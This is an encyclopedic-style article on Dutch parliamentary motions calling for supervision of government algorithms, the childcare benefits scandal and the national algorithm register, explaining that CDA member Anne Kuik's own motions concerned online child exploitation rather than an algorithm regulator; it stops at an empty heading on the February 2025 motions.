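# Anne Kuik and the Dutch parliamentary motions for an algorithm regulator

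## Anne Kuik's record, and who tabled the algorithm motions

Anne Kuik is a Dutch jurist and former politician. From March 2017 to December 2023 she sat for the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA) in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. In 2019 the House called for supervision of the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use to turn data about people into scores, selections or decisions. Two motions on the subject that year bear the names of Kees Verhoeven, of the liberal party Democrats 66 (D66), and Harry van der Molen, a CDA colleague of Kuik's, but neither bears Kuik's name.

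Web searches under Kuik's name for 2017 to 2023 turn up motions on child abuse, human trafficking and online sexual exploitation, but none for an algorithm regulator. She may still have tabled one, and the House's full list of her motions would show whether she did.

### The names on the motions

In the first motion, *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen* of 29 May 2019, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) argued for stronger checks on government algorithms both before and after they come into use. They returned to the subject on 10 September in a second motion with the same title (Verhoeven and Van der Molen, 2019). In a later debate, printed in the proceedings of the Tweede Kamer, Van der Molen confirmed that the first motion was by Verhoeven and himself, and described it as being about a "watchdog" or authority for algorithms. Watchdog, regulator and algorithm supervisor (*algoritmetoezichthouder*)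 here all mean a public body that checks how algorithms are used. The trade magazine Computable also named the pair as the initiators, and quoted Verhoeven as wanting a supervisor that could sometimes refuse an algorithm because the risk of discrimination was too great.

Van der Molen was one of several people who spoke for the CDA on digital subjects in these years. The Tweede Kamer recorded Van Dam as the party's speaker in a 2018 debate on big data. Bontenbal represented the CDA at a later debate of the Digital Affairs committee, according to a Tweede Kamer report. By 2023, Evert Jan Slootweg was handling the subject for the party.

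Members of other parties tabled later motions on algorithms. In June 2020, Buitenweg tabled *Motie van het lid Buitenweg*, on private companies' use of algorithms. In March 2023, Leijten said in *Motie van het lid Leijten* that a supervisory role over the government's own algorithms was desirable.

### How motions and votes work

A motion is a short text in which the House asks the government to do something. It always opens with what the House has observed or considered, followed by the request in a single sentence beginning "requests the government" and a closing formula that returns the House to its agenda. The proposers' names appear at the bottom. Each motion gets a number within a file on its subject. The first algorithm motion, for example, is no. 610 in the file on information and communication technology. If the proposers change the text or add a signatory, the new version gets a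 new number and replaces the old one. They can also have a motion held over and put it to the vote later, as Verhoeven and Van der Molen did in 2019.

An adopted motion carries political weight but does not legally bind the government. A minister who ignores one risks criticism and, in the extreme case, the loss of the House's confidence. Delay is more common. In one of her own motions, described below, Kuik complained that the government had left a request from the House undone for sixteen months.

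The House normally votes by parliamentary group, which consists of the members of one party. The Speaker reads out which groups voted for and against, and the proceedings list individual members only if one of them has asked for a roll call. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019) records the 18 June 2019 vote on the first algorithm motion by group, with Kuik's group, the CDA, in favour. The entry does not show whether Kuik was in the chamber, what she thought of the proposal or whether she had any part in the group's decision, so it does not establish that she personally voted for an algorithm regulator.

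### Kuik's portfolios

Dutch parliamentary groups divide subjects among their members, and the member responsible for a subject usually speaks and tables motions on it. A member's portfolio is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to where to find their motions, since members also sign each other's.

Kuik, born in Emmen in 1987, studied law in Groningen and sat on the city's municipal council from 2010 to 2017. In her first term in the House she spoke for the CDA on development cooperation, secondary vocational education, prevention policy, prostitution and human trafficking. After the March 2021 election, security and terrorism replaced vocational education in her portfolio, which otherwise stayed much the same. She also served on the parliamentary inquiry into gas extraction in Groningen.

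The CDA's (2023) division of subjects within its parliamentary group from 10 May 2023 assigns Kuik justice and security, as well as prevention policy. Slootweg has digital affairs, racism and discrimination, and Van Dijk has benefits and taxation. Going by this list, a CDA motion on discriminatory algorithms in the benefits system would have come from Slootweg or Van Dijk.

When Kuik left the House in December 2023, the Speaker praised her in a farewell address (Tweede Kamer, *Toespraak Voorzitter*, 2023) for standing up for victims of the drug trade, human trafficking and forced prostitution. The Speaker did not mention algorithms or digital policy when discussing Kuik, but called another departing member, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, the digital conscience of the House. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because a farewell address leaves out most of a member's work, but it is consistent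 with the portfolios.

### What Kuik asked for on digital matters

Kuik did work on internet issues, almost always on adults exploiting children online. She signed a motion (Van der Graaf, Kuik and colleagues, 2020) for an online outreach programme to find victims of sexual abuse and exploitation who would otherwise stay out of sight. The third signatory was Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party (PvdA), a different politician with a similar surname. *Motie van de leden Kuik en Van der Graaf* (Kuik and Van der Graaf, 2020), dated 2 July 2020, addressed websites that encourage anorexia, where some users manipulate vulnerable minors into sending sexual images.

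On the same day, Van der Graaf (2020), in *Motie van het lid Van der Graaf c.s*, asked the government for an online detection strategy, a plan for how the police find offenders on the internet, with specific vulnerable groups as a priority. Sixteen months later, the government had not produced one. On 3 November 2021, Kuik, Bikker and colleagues (2021) raised the matter again in *Motie van het lid Kuik c.s*, no. 233 in the file on child abuse. They noted that the minister had made another promise to sharpen detection without saying how or by when. They asked the government to prioritise the strategy, explain how it related to available capacity, and inform the House within three months.

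Four members signed that version: Kuik, Mirjam Bikker of the Christian Union, Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party and Ingrid Michon-Derkzen of the liberal VVD. Six days later, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Kuik c.s* (Kuik, Bikker and colleagues, 2021) replaced it as no. 236. The wording was the same, but Lisa Westerveld of GreenLeft had also signed. The House adopted the new version that day. The proceedings of the Tweede Kamer (2021) list eighteen groups and single members in favour, including the CDA, and none against.

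Kuik's other motions of 2021 concerned police records and sex platforms. Kuik and Bikker (2021), in *Motie van de leden Kuik en Bikker*, wanted the police to register an incident as both sexual violence against a child and human trafficking when both applied, because single registration hid how often the two overlap. Wiersma, Bikker and Kuik also tabled a motion on age checks for online sex platforms and a duty on those platforms to report child abuse to the police. The Dutch word for that duty, *meldplicht*, is also used in the debate on government algorithms, where it means a duty on public bodies to report algorithms that seriously affect people.

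The House adopted both motions on 29 June 2021, the platform motion in amended form. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Mensenhandel en prostitutie* (2021), only the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, voted against the motion on police registration, and only BIJ1, a small left-wing party, voted against the platform motion. Bikker and Kuiken, not Kuik, tabled another motion on the same list, for the use of decoy profiles and a web crawler, a program that searches websites automatically.

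As far as is known, Kuik came closest to asking for a regulator in November 2022, when she sent the Minister of Justice and Security nine written questions about the exploitation of minors on YouTube (Kuik, 2022, *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA)*). The House does not vote on such questions. Kuik was responding to a video about how far YouTubers go for views. She asked how major Dutch influencers could use sexualised pictures of underage girls as clickbait when YouTube's own policy forbids it, and whether such material feeds deepfake pornography. In the sixth question, she pointed to the labour inspectorate, which protects young people in many other sectors, and asked what possibilities already existed for setting up a supervisor (*toezichthouder*, the ordinary Dutch word for a regulator) for abuses on YouTube and other social media. The supervisor she had in mind would have monitored video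 makers and platforms, and none of the nine questions mentions algorithms.

Four months later, Kuik and Slootweg asked about an article that named social media as a major cause of mental illness in teenage girls. *Vragen van de leden Slootweg en Kuik (beiden CDA)* (Slootweg, Kuik and Van Huffelen, 2023) records the exchange. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs, did not accept a simple, direct causal link because research pointed both ways. But she accepted that problematic use harms young people, and cited a rise in the share of adolescents affected from 3.8% in 2017 to 5.3% in 2021. She also said users can end up in a funnel of one-sided content, for example about depression, which can worsen an existing low mood.

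That passage is the closest the exchanges and motions described here come to discussing algorithms, and it concerns systems belonging to private companies. Van Huffelen conceded that supervision of children's rights online was fragmented, with several bodies each covering a part, including the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) and the media regulator. She announced expert meetings to look for gaps.

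The last of these initiatives, *Motie van de leden Kuik en Verkuijlen* (Kuik and Verkuijlen, 2023), came on 13 June 2023 and dealt with unwanted sexting, the spread of sexual photos or videos without consent. Kuik and Ruud Verkuijlen, a former police officer in the VVD group, noted that fewer victims of online sexual violence had come forward in 2021 but thought it unlikely that incidents had declined. They argued that online detection tools could do much to spot and stop such behaviour, and asked the government which new technologies could improve the protection of children in detection, response, prevention and support for victims. The motion is no. 102 in the voting list of the Tweede Kamer (2023). A government letter published by the Tweede Kamer in the following parliamentary year formally disposes of it, a step that normally follows adoption.

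Verhoeven and Van der Molen tabled the algorithm motions because they were worried about how the state's software affects citizens, and they wanted someone to supervise its use. Kuik's proposals instead called on the state to do more to protect children from private individuals and companies, if necessary with better technology. The two aims are compatible, and both would apply to a detection tool used by the police, which would itself be a government algorithm in need of supervision. Kuik did not raise this point in her motions of 2021 and 2023.

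### How public bodies select people for checks

The state's algorithms matter most to citizens when they decide whom officials will examine. A tax office or municipal benefits department cannot check every file by hand, but it can use a model to compare each file with past cases and give it a risk score. Staff then look at the files with the highest scores. The score does not itself take away anyone's benefit, but it does determine who has to produce documents.

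The method can discriminate without anyone intending it. If inspectors checked certain groups more closely in the past, the old data contain more violations from those groups, and inspectors who follow a model built on those data will return to the same people. Leaving out nationality or gender does not fully solve this, because other data can stand in for them. In June 2022, *Motie van het lid Bouchallikh c.s* (Bouchallikh, 2022) cited journalists' findings that municipalities still used predictive models of this kind, and named postcode and income as possible stand-ins. A month earlier, *Motie van het lid Koekkoek* (Koekkoek, 2022) had cited a Court of Audit finding that algorithms in central government did not always meet the Court's basic requirements, partly because of poor testing beforehand.

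How much protection a human check provides is still in dispute. *Motie van het lid Six Dijkstra* (Six Dijkstra, February 2025) summarised the AP's position that public bodies may select people by algorithm only if they regularly investigate and counter the risk of discrimination, a human intervenes meaningfully, selection has no other significant automatic consequences, and the people concerned can know about it. According to Ergin (2025), in *Motie van het lid Ergin*, the government took the more permissive view that such selection needs no specific law when consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention, and therefore did not intend to give the House its list of possibly illegal algorithms. Kathmann and Six Dijkstra proposed, in the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025), that citizens should always be told when automated risk selection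 had contributed to a decision about them.

Because of the childcare benefits scandal, a human check alone reassures few people in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance towards the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often reclaimed the whole allowance for a year, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also used a model trained on earlier cases to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. For some years, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The AP concluded in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

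The model helped determine which families came under suspicion, but harsh recovery rules, officials who suspected entire groups of parents, and courts that upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years caused much of the harm. Many families lost homes or jobs. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, twenty months after Verhoeven and Van der Molen tabled their first motion.

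## The 2019 motions and the government's first answer

In June 2018, a year before the 2019 motions, Verhoeven tabled a motion on state algorithms that considerably affect citizens, in a debate printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*. He wanted the government to aim to publish how these algorithms worked, their source code, and information about the data files. If there were weighty reasons not to publish, a technical audit should check for unintended discrimination or other harm, and the government should publish the result.

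Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection, asked Verhoeven to defer the motion and promised a letter. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2018) contains his reply, dated 9 October 2018. Dekker agreed that government algorithms should be as transparent as possible, but doubted that source code would help most people. A single agency may run hundreds or even thousands of simple decision trees, most of which seemed to translate published rules one for one. Publishing them would add work and little insight. With neural networks, even full access may not reveal why the system reached a result. Dekker therefore thought it could be better to explain in plain language the algorithm's purpose, the kind of data it uses and the variables that decided the outcome.

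He also listed five drawbacks of compulsory transparency. Requiring explainability could rule out useful complex algorithms. Publication could expose trade secrets and so discourage investment, and training data may contain personal information. Fraudsters who know the thresholds in a risk model can stay below them. Every extra duty also takes up officials' time.

Case law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, already required public bodies to give some account of automated decisions. Dekker noted in the letter that they had no such duty in advance for risk models used only to decide where inspectors should look. Citizens could request information about these models under the freedom of information act, but the public body might be entitled to refuse. The law therefore required the least openness about the type of system the tax authority was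 using to select parents for checks.

Dekker thought it was too early to judge the motion, because working groups were still drafting guidelines, and asked Verhoeven to wait until early 2019. Verhoeven had meanwhile turned to supervision. Computable reported on a D66 action plan in which he proposed creating an algorithm watchdog and investing 25 million euros in artificial intelligence. His concern extended beyond the state, since he argued in the plan that supervisors must be able to check companies properly.

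### The text of the May 2019 motion

On 29 May 2019 the public broadcaster NOS reported that the government was using predictive algorithms on a large scale (ECP, 2019). Verhoeven tabled the motion with Van der Molen the same day.

Verhoeven and Van der Molen gave four grounds:

- Public bodies everywhere were applying algorithms without oversight or control.
- These bodies thought too little beforehand about possible harm, such as exclusion or discrimination.
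- Several organisations had warned about what automated government does to people. One was the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation.
- Both the thinking beforehand and the checking afterwards needed strengthening, for datasets as well as algorithms.

They then asked the government for a guideline on algorithms that could have far-reaching consequences for civil rights. It had to include at least a method of disclosure and an impact analysis of both the dataset and the algorithm, examining whom a system could harm and how. The disclosure clause was milder than the 2018 motion because it did not mention source code and let the government choose the form of disclosure. The public register later became one such form.

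They also asked the government to propose a way to supervise its use of algorithms, "including the datasets used". The datasets matter because a supervisor who inspects only the program can miss discrimination that comes from the records of past checks. Unlike the guideline, the supervision they requested was not limited to algorithms with far-reaching consequences.

The motion's text does not require a new body, so the government could comply by proposing a better division of labour among existing supervisors. Verhoeven wanted more, and told the press about a supervisor that could refuse an algorithm. Computable reported that the two parties proposed a body that would decide when the use of algorithms was legitimate. That comes close to a licensing system, which is much stronger than ordinary supervision. The motion's looser wording may have made it easier to support, but it also allowed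 the government to reject the watchdog and still say it had answered the House.

### The vote

According to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale Overheid*, Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, immediately responded that he was very sympathetic to the motion. He asked its proposers to postpone it because he and Dekker were preparing a letter for after the summer recess. Verhoeven complained that the state was adding algorithms quickly while politicians were slow to find ways to control them. He already had two motions on hold and did not want a third. When the Speaker pressed Knops for a verdict, he advised the House against the motion.

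The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale Overheid* (2019) records that the House held the motion over at Verhoeven's request on 4 June. The House voted on it two weeks later, well before the promised letter.

The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) adopted the motion on 18 June 2019. Its website lists ten groups in favour, shown here with the seats they won in 2017: the PVV (20), CDA (19), D66 (19), SP (14), GroenLinks (14), PvdA (9), PvdD (5), 50PLUS (4), SGP (3) and DENK (3). Together they held 110 of the 150 seats. The Speaker did not name the groups against, but the proceedings of 4 June name every group in the House in another vote. The groups on that list that did not support the motion were the VVD (33), the Christian Union (5) and Forum for Democracy (2).

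D66 and the CDA, Kuik's party, went against the state secretary's advice and supported the motion, while their partners in the governing coalition, the VVD and the Christian Union, opposed it.

### Middendorp's alternative

The VVD did not object to supervision as such. On the day Verhoeven tabled his motion, Jan Middendorp of the VVD launched *Menselijke grip op algoritmen* ("Human control of algorithms"), an *initiatiefnota*, which is a policy paper in which a member of the House puts proposals to the government. It covered both companies and public bodies. Middendorp wanted, among other things, a knowledge centre shared by the layers of government, simplified explanations for people affected by algorithmic decisions, quality labels, and a task force to design a workable framework for supervision. He also wanted supervision to leave room for innovation and be manageable for small firms.

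On 20 June, two days after the vote, Middendorp and Drost (2019), in *Motie van de leden Middendorp en Drost*, set conditions for the government's plans. They wanted the guideline to cover risk-based selection, internal risk control and reporting to society, without making innovation in public services impossible. They also wanted the proposal on supervision to expressly take the results of algorithm use into account. Middendorp's group and Nico Drost's Christian Union had just voted against the request for a guideline and a proposal on supervision, and were now trying to shape both. Verhoeven later said the House had adopted this motion too before the summer.

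The motion by Verhoeven and Van der Molen emphasised the data that go into a system, while the one by Middendorp and Drost emphasised the results that come out. A supervisor looking for discrimination needs to examine both, because the results can show that one group is selected more often and the data can help explain why.

### The request for a reporting duty

The House debated the subject again on 10 September 2019, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de Raad van State over de digitalisering van de overheid*. Verhoeven said the government had admitted, in reply to questions from D66, that it did not know which algorithms municipalities, provinces, water boards and agencies were using. He asked for a reporting duty as part of the plans for a watchdog.

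Middendorp asked which algorithms public bodies would have to report. Verhoeven said he wanted the watchdog to check only those that affect people's lives, for example by allocating benefits or placing someone under suspicion of fraud. Public bodies would judge for themselves what to report, and the watchdog could step in if they left out a harmful system. He compared this to the existing duty to report data breaches.

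Middendorp found the comparison too easy. He said a data breach is a single event that everyone wants to prevent, whereas it is uncertain whether a given algorithm discriminates. This is a weakness in Verhoeven's scheme if bodies report only what they consider harmful, because an organisation that has never tested its model for bias will see nothing to report. It is less of a problem if the duty to report depends on what the algorithm is used for. Van der Molen sided with Verhoeven, pointing out that the AP had no detectives in the field either and relied on outside information.

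The two sides were closer on the supervisor itself. Middendorp said the VVD had long argued for one and that he preferred it to a separate watchdog in every ministry.

Knops had already commissioned a study of supervision. He offered to have it also consider a reporting point for all public bodies, where citizens and others could turn when something went wrong. Such a reporting point would not oblige public bodies to declare their own algorithms. The same day, Verhoeven and Van der Molen proposed that obligation in their second motion, no. 632. They asked the government to include a reporting duty for far-reaching algorithms in its proposal on supervision, and to inform the House before the budget debate. They also wrote that the House had already called for "independent supervision", although the May motion does not contain the word "independent".

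The House adopted the motion, according to *Onderzoek Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen door de overheid* (Frissen, van Eck and Drouen, 2019), the study Knops's ministry commissioned. The study does not record how the groups voted.

### The guidelines and the study of supervision

The government answered the request for a guideline first. On 8 October 2019 Dekker sent the House guidelines for public bodies that use algorithms, with rules on risk awareness, explainability, accountability and auditing. One rule was that public bodies should in principle avoid algorithms too complex to explain reasonably. An annex covered informing the general public. The guidelines had no statutory force of their own, and the government said it would work towards safeguards that could go into law.

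Valerie Frissen, Marlies van Eck and Thijs Drouen, working for the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, studied the question of supervision. They had eight weeks, from 30 September to 25 November 2019. They reviewed legislation and literature, held semi-structured interviews with twelve organisations and five outside experts, and discussed the subject with a sounding board of officials. Because time was short, they concentrated on central government, although Verhoeven's examples had included municipalities.

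The government first asked whether supervisors had a legal basis for examining government algorithms, and found no gap. It reasoned that an algorithm is a means of carrying out a public task, so whoever supervises the task can also examine the algorithm. The inspectorates, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Court of Audit, the central government's own audit service and the National Ombudsman each covered part of the field. General administrative law obliges everyone to give a supervisor all reasonable cooperation, even when a private company built the software and wants to protect its intellectual property.

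Frissen and colleagues then asked what supervisors were doing in practice and found that they were doing very little. None of the organisations studied was investigating government algorithms structurally. They called the effort "rudimentary", mostly limited to exploring the subject and developing a view of how to supervise it. The few exceptions were the audit service, which was testing a method of investigation; the labour inspectorate, which was preparing for a new task on discrimination in recruitment; and the Court of Audit, which had examined learning algorithms at the tax authority.

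Even so, they advised against a separate supervisor for now. They argued that judging an algorithm requires knowledge of the work it is used for, which existing supervisors have. A new body could also create legal uncertainty, because the other supervisors are independent and would not have to follow its judgement. Since nobody yet had much experience, they recommended a review after two years.

Interviewees were also sceptical about the reporting duty. They agreed that neither the government nor the supervisors had a good overview of the algorithms in use, but questioned what counted as far-reaching. They asked whether the duty would cover an economic model at a planning agency, or the system that helps decide when to close the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam. A list could also give false assurance. Under the old data protection act, organisations had to notify the supervisor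 of automated data processing. The supervisor registered the processing without first checking whether it was lawful, yet organisations and citizens took registration as approval.

Frissen and colleagues proposed requiring public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before using an algorithm. If risks remained, the public body would have to consult the supervisor for its field, as the GDPR already requires for some uses of personal data. They also recommended a statutory duty of care and periodic external audits.

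### Powers and their use

One objection to the advice is that supervisors may have sufficient powers without using them, and Frissen and colleagues' own findings support it. The Ombudsman and the Institute for Human Rights lacked the staff and facilities to analyse systems. The justice inspectorate said it would need extra money to take algorithms seriously. Several organisations struggled to recruit specialists on government salaries in a tight labour market. Supervisors choose their subjects based on risk and capacity, so they had to weigh algorithms against everything else on their agendas.

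The shortage was therefore of people, money and priority. That alone does not justify a new body, which would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists and learn each policy field from scratch. Giving existing supervisors money and a firm assignment might have achieved more, sooner. But the absence of a legal gap is a poor reason to wait, because waiting does not fix the shortage, and the reviewers would have learned little from two more years without structural investigation.

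Frissen and colleagues concluded that supervisors had enough powers to investigate, but Verhoeven wanted a supervisor that could also stop a public body from using an algorithm. The Ombudsman can criticise a public body but cannot forbid it to use one. Prior consultation comes closest to what Verhoeven wanted, but it applies only if the public body itself judges that a risk remains.

The childcare benefits scandal offers some support to both sides. The AP reached its verdict on the tax authority without a new algorithm supervisor or a new law on algorithms, but it did so seven years after the scoring began.

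### The government's answer of April 2020

The government sent the study to the House on 20 December 2019 and gave its own position on 20 April 2020. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020) contains that position and is also the reply to Middendorp's paper. Dekker, Knops and Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, wrote that they did not consider a separate supervisor advisable for now. They saw no legal gap large enough to justify one and feared that it would overlap and compete with existing supervisors, especially the AP.

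The government's fear of overlap went further than the study. Frissen and colleagues had described a system in which several supervisors looked at the same work from different angles. They saw nothing wrong with that in itself, but were concerned about conflicting judgements. The government also said a new supervisor would get in the way of the AP, to which it later gave the coordinating role.

The ministers also rejected the reporting duty. Instead, they promised to develop an impact assessment for algorithms, which they could link to prior consultation of a supervisor and possibly to a duty to publish. Verhoeven and Van der Molen had asked for an impact analysis as part of the guideline in May 2019, so eleven months later the government was offering a version of their first request in place of their later one. An assessment makes an organisation think about a system before using it, but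 does not inform outsiders that the system exists, as a reporting duty would. Only compulsory publication would have given the House the overview it lacked.

The government accepted that supervision in practice should become more structural. It would talk to the supervisors about working together and sharing knowledge, and would explore having its audit service regularly audit central government algorithms.

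The ministers responded more warmly to Middendorp, writing that they were often on the same track, but they still turned down several of his ideas. They did not want a single knowledge centre, because various platforms for cooperation already existed. They also rejected a general setting that would let people allow or refuse algorithms everywhere at once. Under the GDPR, consent must be informed and given for a specific purpose, and public bodies often process data on the basis of a public task, which does not require consent. For companies, the government preferred to wait for European rules. It would decide on a task force around the summer.

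### Where matters stood at the end of 2020

By October 2020 the government had told the House about a project group of civil servants working on standards and supervision for algorithms. On 20 November Dekker responded to three further studies, and in December he answered the House's questions about that response. His answers are printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020). He maintained that existing law already covered algorithms, because administrative law and the GDPR applied whether or not a decision involved one, and that public bodies needed a clearer explanation of the existing rules.

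Dekker said a human check is adequate only if officials can set the system's advice aside, which they cannot do properly without understanding how the system works. He also confirmed a plan to let developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in specific cases to remove discriminatory effects from a model. The 2019 guidelines were still being evaluated. The government would consider in the first quarter of 2021 whether to turn parts of them into law, and it expected European proposals on artificial intelligence in the same period.

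Members of the House disagreed about this progress when they met Dekker and Knops on 10 December 2020. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2021) records that Middendorp praised the government's steps on supervision and hoped that the project group's results would be ready for the next coalition talks. Nevin Özütok of GroenLinks asked the ministers to consider a specialised supervisor, a binding human rights test and a ban on self-learning algorithms in government tasks. Verhoeven asked why there had been so little progress on the algorithm watchdog, and urged Middendorp to bring his paper to a full debate so that the House could press for a watchdog "with teeth".

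Van der Molen wanted to know which departments were using algorithms and how, a more basic question that he felt the minister had not addressed in the letters. He suggested a digital package leaflet, like the one that comes with medicine, to tell citizens when an algorithm plays a part in a government process.

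## The public register of government algorithms

The House first asked for a national algorithm register in the debate on the childcare benefits scandal. On 19 January 2021, four days after the government resigned, GroenLinks leader Jesse Klaver tabled the motion with seven co-signers, none of them from the CDA: Azarkan (DENK), Jetten (D66), Marijnissen (SP), Ploumen (PvdA), Ouwehand (PvdD), Van Brenk (50PLUS) and the independent member Van Kooten-Arissen.

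Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s*, warned that place of birth, postcode or even an IP address could stand in for nationality in a risk model. They asked the government to exclude nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from every risk model and blacklist in the public sector, and to make sure that self-learning algorithms did not use them either. They also asked for a register of the government's algorithms, their purposes and their datasets, so that "everyone" could watch for discrimination. Through this register public bodies would report to the public, while Verhoeven and Van der Molen had wanted them to report to a supervisor.

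The House adopted the motion on 26 January 2021. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* lists thirteen groups and single members in favour, including the CDA. Of the groups named in that day's other votes, only the PVV and Forum for Democracy are missing from the list. The VVD and the Christian Union supported this motion after opposing the first algorithm motion in 2019, which the PVV had supported.

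In its letter of 29 January, printed by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the government addressed the request about data. The social affairs ministry was already making an inventory of how social security bodies used nationality. The government said it would extend this inventory to all of central government and include ethnicity and place of birth, but the register took longer.

### Origin and launch

Eddie van Marum, the state secretary for the interior, wrote in September 2025 that the government had launched the register partly because of the Klaver motion. His letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), does not mention the 2019 motions. Those motions were clearly forerunners, since one asked for a method of disclosure and the other for a reporting duty, but only the Klaver motion's link to the register is on record. Amsterdam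 had also shown that a register was feasible by putting its own online in September 2020.

Van Marum wrote in September 2025 that the register had started in early 2022. But in a letter of 18 December, also printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he put its start in December 2022. The later date is probably right, because he added that the register had existed for three years.

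### How the register works

Public bodies write their own entries in the register. A ministry, municipality, water board or agency opens an account, describes an algorithm in a standard set of fields and publishes the entry on a public website. The interior ministry offers help, but Van Marum told the Tweede Kamer that each body is responsible for filling in the register correctly and completely.

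The register sorts algorithms into three categories:

- Category A is for high-risk AI systems, a term from the European Union's AI Act.
- Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, including those that select people for checks.
- Category C is for other algorithms.

Algorithms that are not artificial intelligence can also belong in the register. A short list of fixed rules can count as impactful if it helps decide how the state treats someone.

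An entry should explain how the algorithm works, its purpose and impact, the reasons for and against using it, its legal basis, how staff check and correct its results, and how the body manages risks such as discrimination. Another field records any impact assessment.

Registration is not required by law. At the Tweede Kamer's request, Van Marum examined whether it should be, and in September 2025 he told the chamber that a legal duty was "not (yet)" opportune. He expected more from agreements between public bodies and from the Algorithm Framework, a government guide to the rules on algorithms, which he wanted to develop into a standard that independent auditors could test against. As far as is known, parliament has not adopted a registration duty since.

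### An entry from the health inspectorate

The health inspectorate's entry for a system called NiZo shows what a member of the public can find out. These are the details in the summary that the Algorithm Register displayed in spring 2026:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | New care providers fill in a form when they register. The form goes into NiZo, where a decision tree helps the inspectorate decide which providers to look at first. |
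| Last change | 16 April 2026 |
| Template | Publication Standard 1.0 |
| Category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | DPIA |
| Status | In use |

A new care provider can learn from this that its answers on the form affect how soon the inspectorate takes an interest, that the system follows set rules, and that the inspectorate considers the system's effect serious enough for category B. DPIA stands for data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky uses of personal data.

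The summary is the kind of plain-language explanation that Dekker had preferred over source code in 2018. It leaves out which answers move a provider up the list and what the assessment found. Providers also cannot learn from any entry whether the algorithm picked them out, because the register describes systems, not individual cases. To use the register, someone who receives a letter from a public body must already suspect that an algorithm was involved and then guess which one.

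### The exemption for law enforcement

The register originally left out all law enforcement algorithms. Renske Leijten of the SP objected in March 2023 with motion no. 987, which became no. 1001 when she amended it before the vote. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* contains the new text. Leijten noted that the register was not binding, that many algorithms were missing from it, and that those used in law enforcement can have drastic consequences. She asked the government to drop the blanket exemption. The government could still withhold an algorithm if publication would harm an investigation, but it would have to give reasons and let the supervisor inspect how the algorithm worked.

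The House adopted the amended motion on 4 April 2023. The SP, GroenLinks, PvdA, D66, the Christian Union, the PVV and nine other groups and single members voted in favour. The CDA and the VVD voted against.

In a committee debate on 28 January 2025, Jesse Six Dijkstra of the party New Social Contract (NSC) described one example, Preselect Recidive, an algorithm the Public Prosecution Service uses to estimate whether a young person will reoffend (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2025). He said it was highly error-prone and could determine whether young people were referred to Halt, a scheme that keeps young offenders out of court, or prosecuted, which might leave them with a criminal record. He added that they were not even told the algorithm existed.

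Exemptions still exist, but in November 2025 the interior ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025) wrote that public bodies must be able to justify why an algorithm is exempt. This partly meets Leijten's demand for reasons. However, having to justify an exemption when asked is a weaker requirement than having to announce it, and outsiders can hardly ask about an algorithm they have never heard of.

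### Attempts to make registration compulsory

On the day it adopted Leijten's motion, the House rejected motion no. 992, by Stephan van Baarle of DENK and Barbara Kathmann of the PvdA, which would have required public bodies to register all high-risk algorithms. According to the Tweede Kamer, neither D66 nor the CDA voted for it, although members of those two parties had proposed a reporting duty for far-reaching algorithms in 2019. The voting record does not include reasons. The House unanimously adopted a motion by Slootweg of the CDA asking that all public bodies tell residents within two years which personal data and algorithms they use in decisions.

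In the committee debate of January 2025, Marieke Koekkoek of Volt said that the Tweede Kamer had adopted a motion for a compulsory register more than three years earlier, and that successive governments had replied that they would wait for the AI Act. She wanted the law to require registration. Kathmann also asked the government to make the register less optional, and promoted a five-star model devised by civil society organisations, in which an algorithm earns one star each for being published, explained, checked, testable and open.

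Some MPs doubted that more entries would solve the problem. Buijsse of the VVD preferred to prevent errors through common design principles for public services. Vermeer of the BBB, a farmers' party, asked whether a register would bring real transparency if the government did not also map the databases behind the algorithms. He did not want the tax authority to have to publish information that would help people evade its checks, and Kathmann agreed that it did not have to.

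The speakers gave different figures for how incomplete the register was. Koekkoek said it held 600 of an estimated 16,000 algorithms, or just under 4%, but she also said it covered only 2% of those that directly affect citizens. Kathmann cited a figure of 2% of all government algorithms, which she attributed to the Open State Foundation, a group that campaigns for open government. The two figures for the whole government cannot both be right, since 600 is 2% of 30,000, not of 16,000. Public bodies decide for themselves what to register, so the register cannot show how many algorithms the government uses in total.

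### The motions of February 2025

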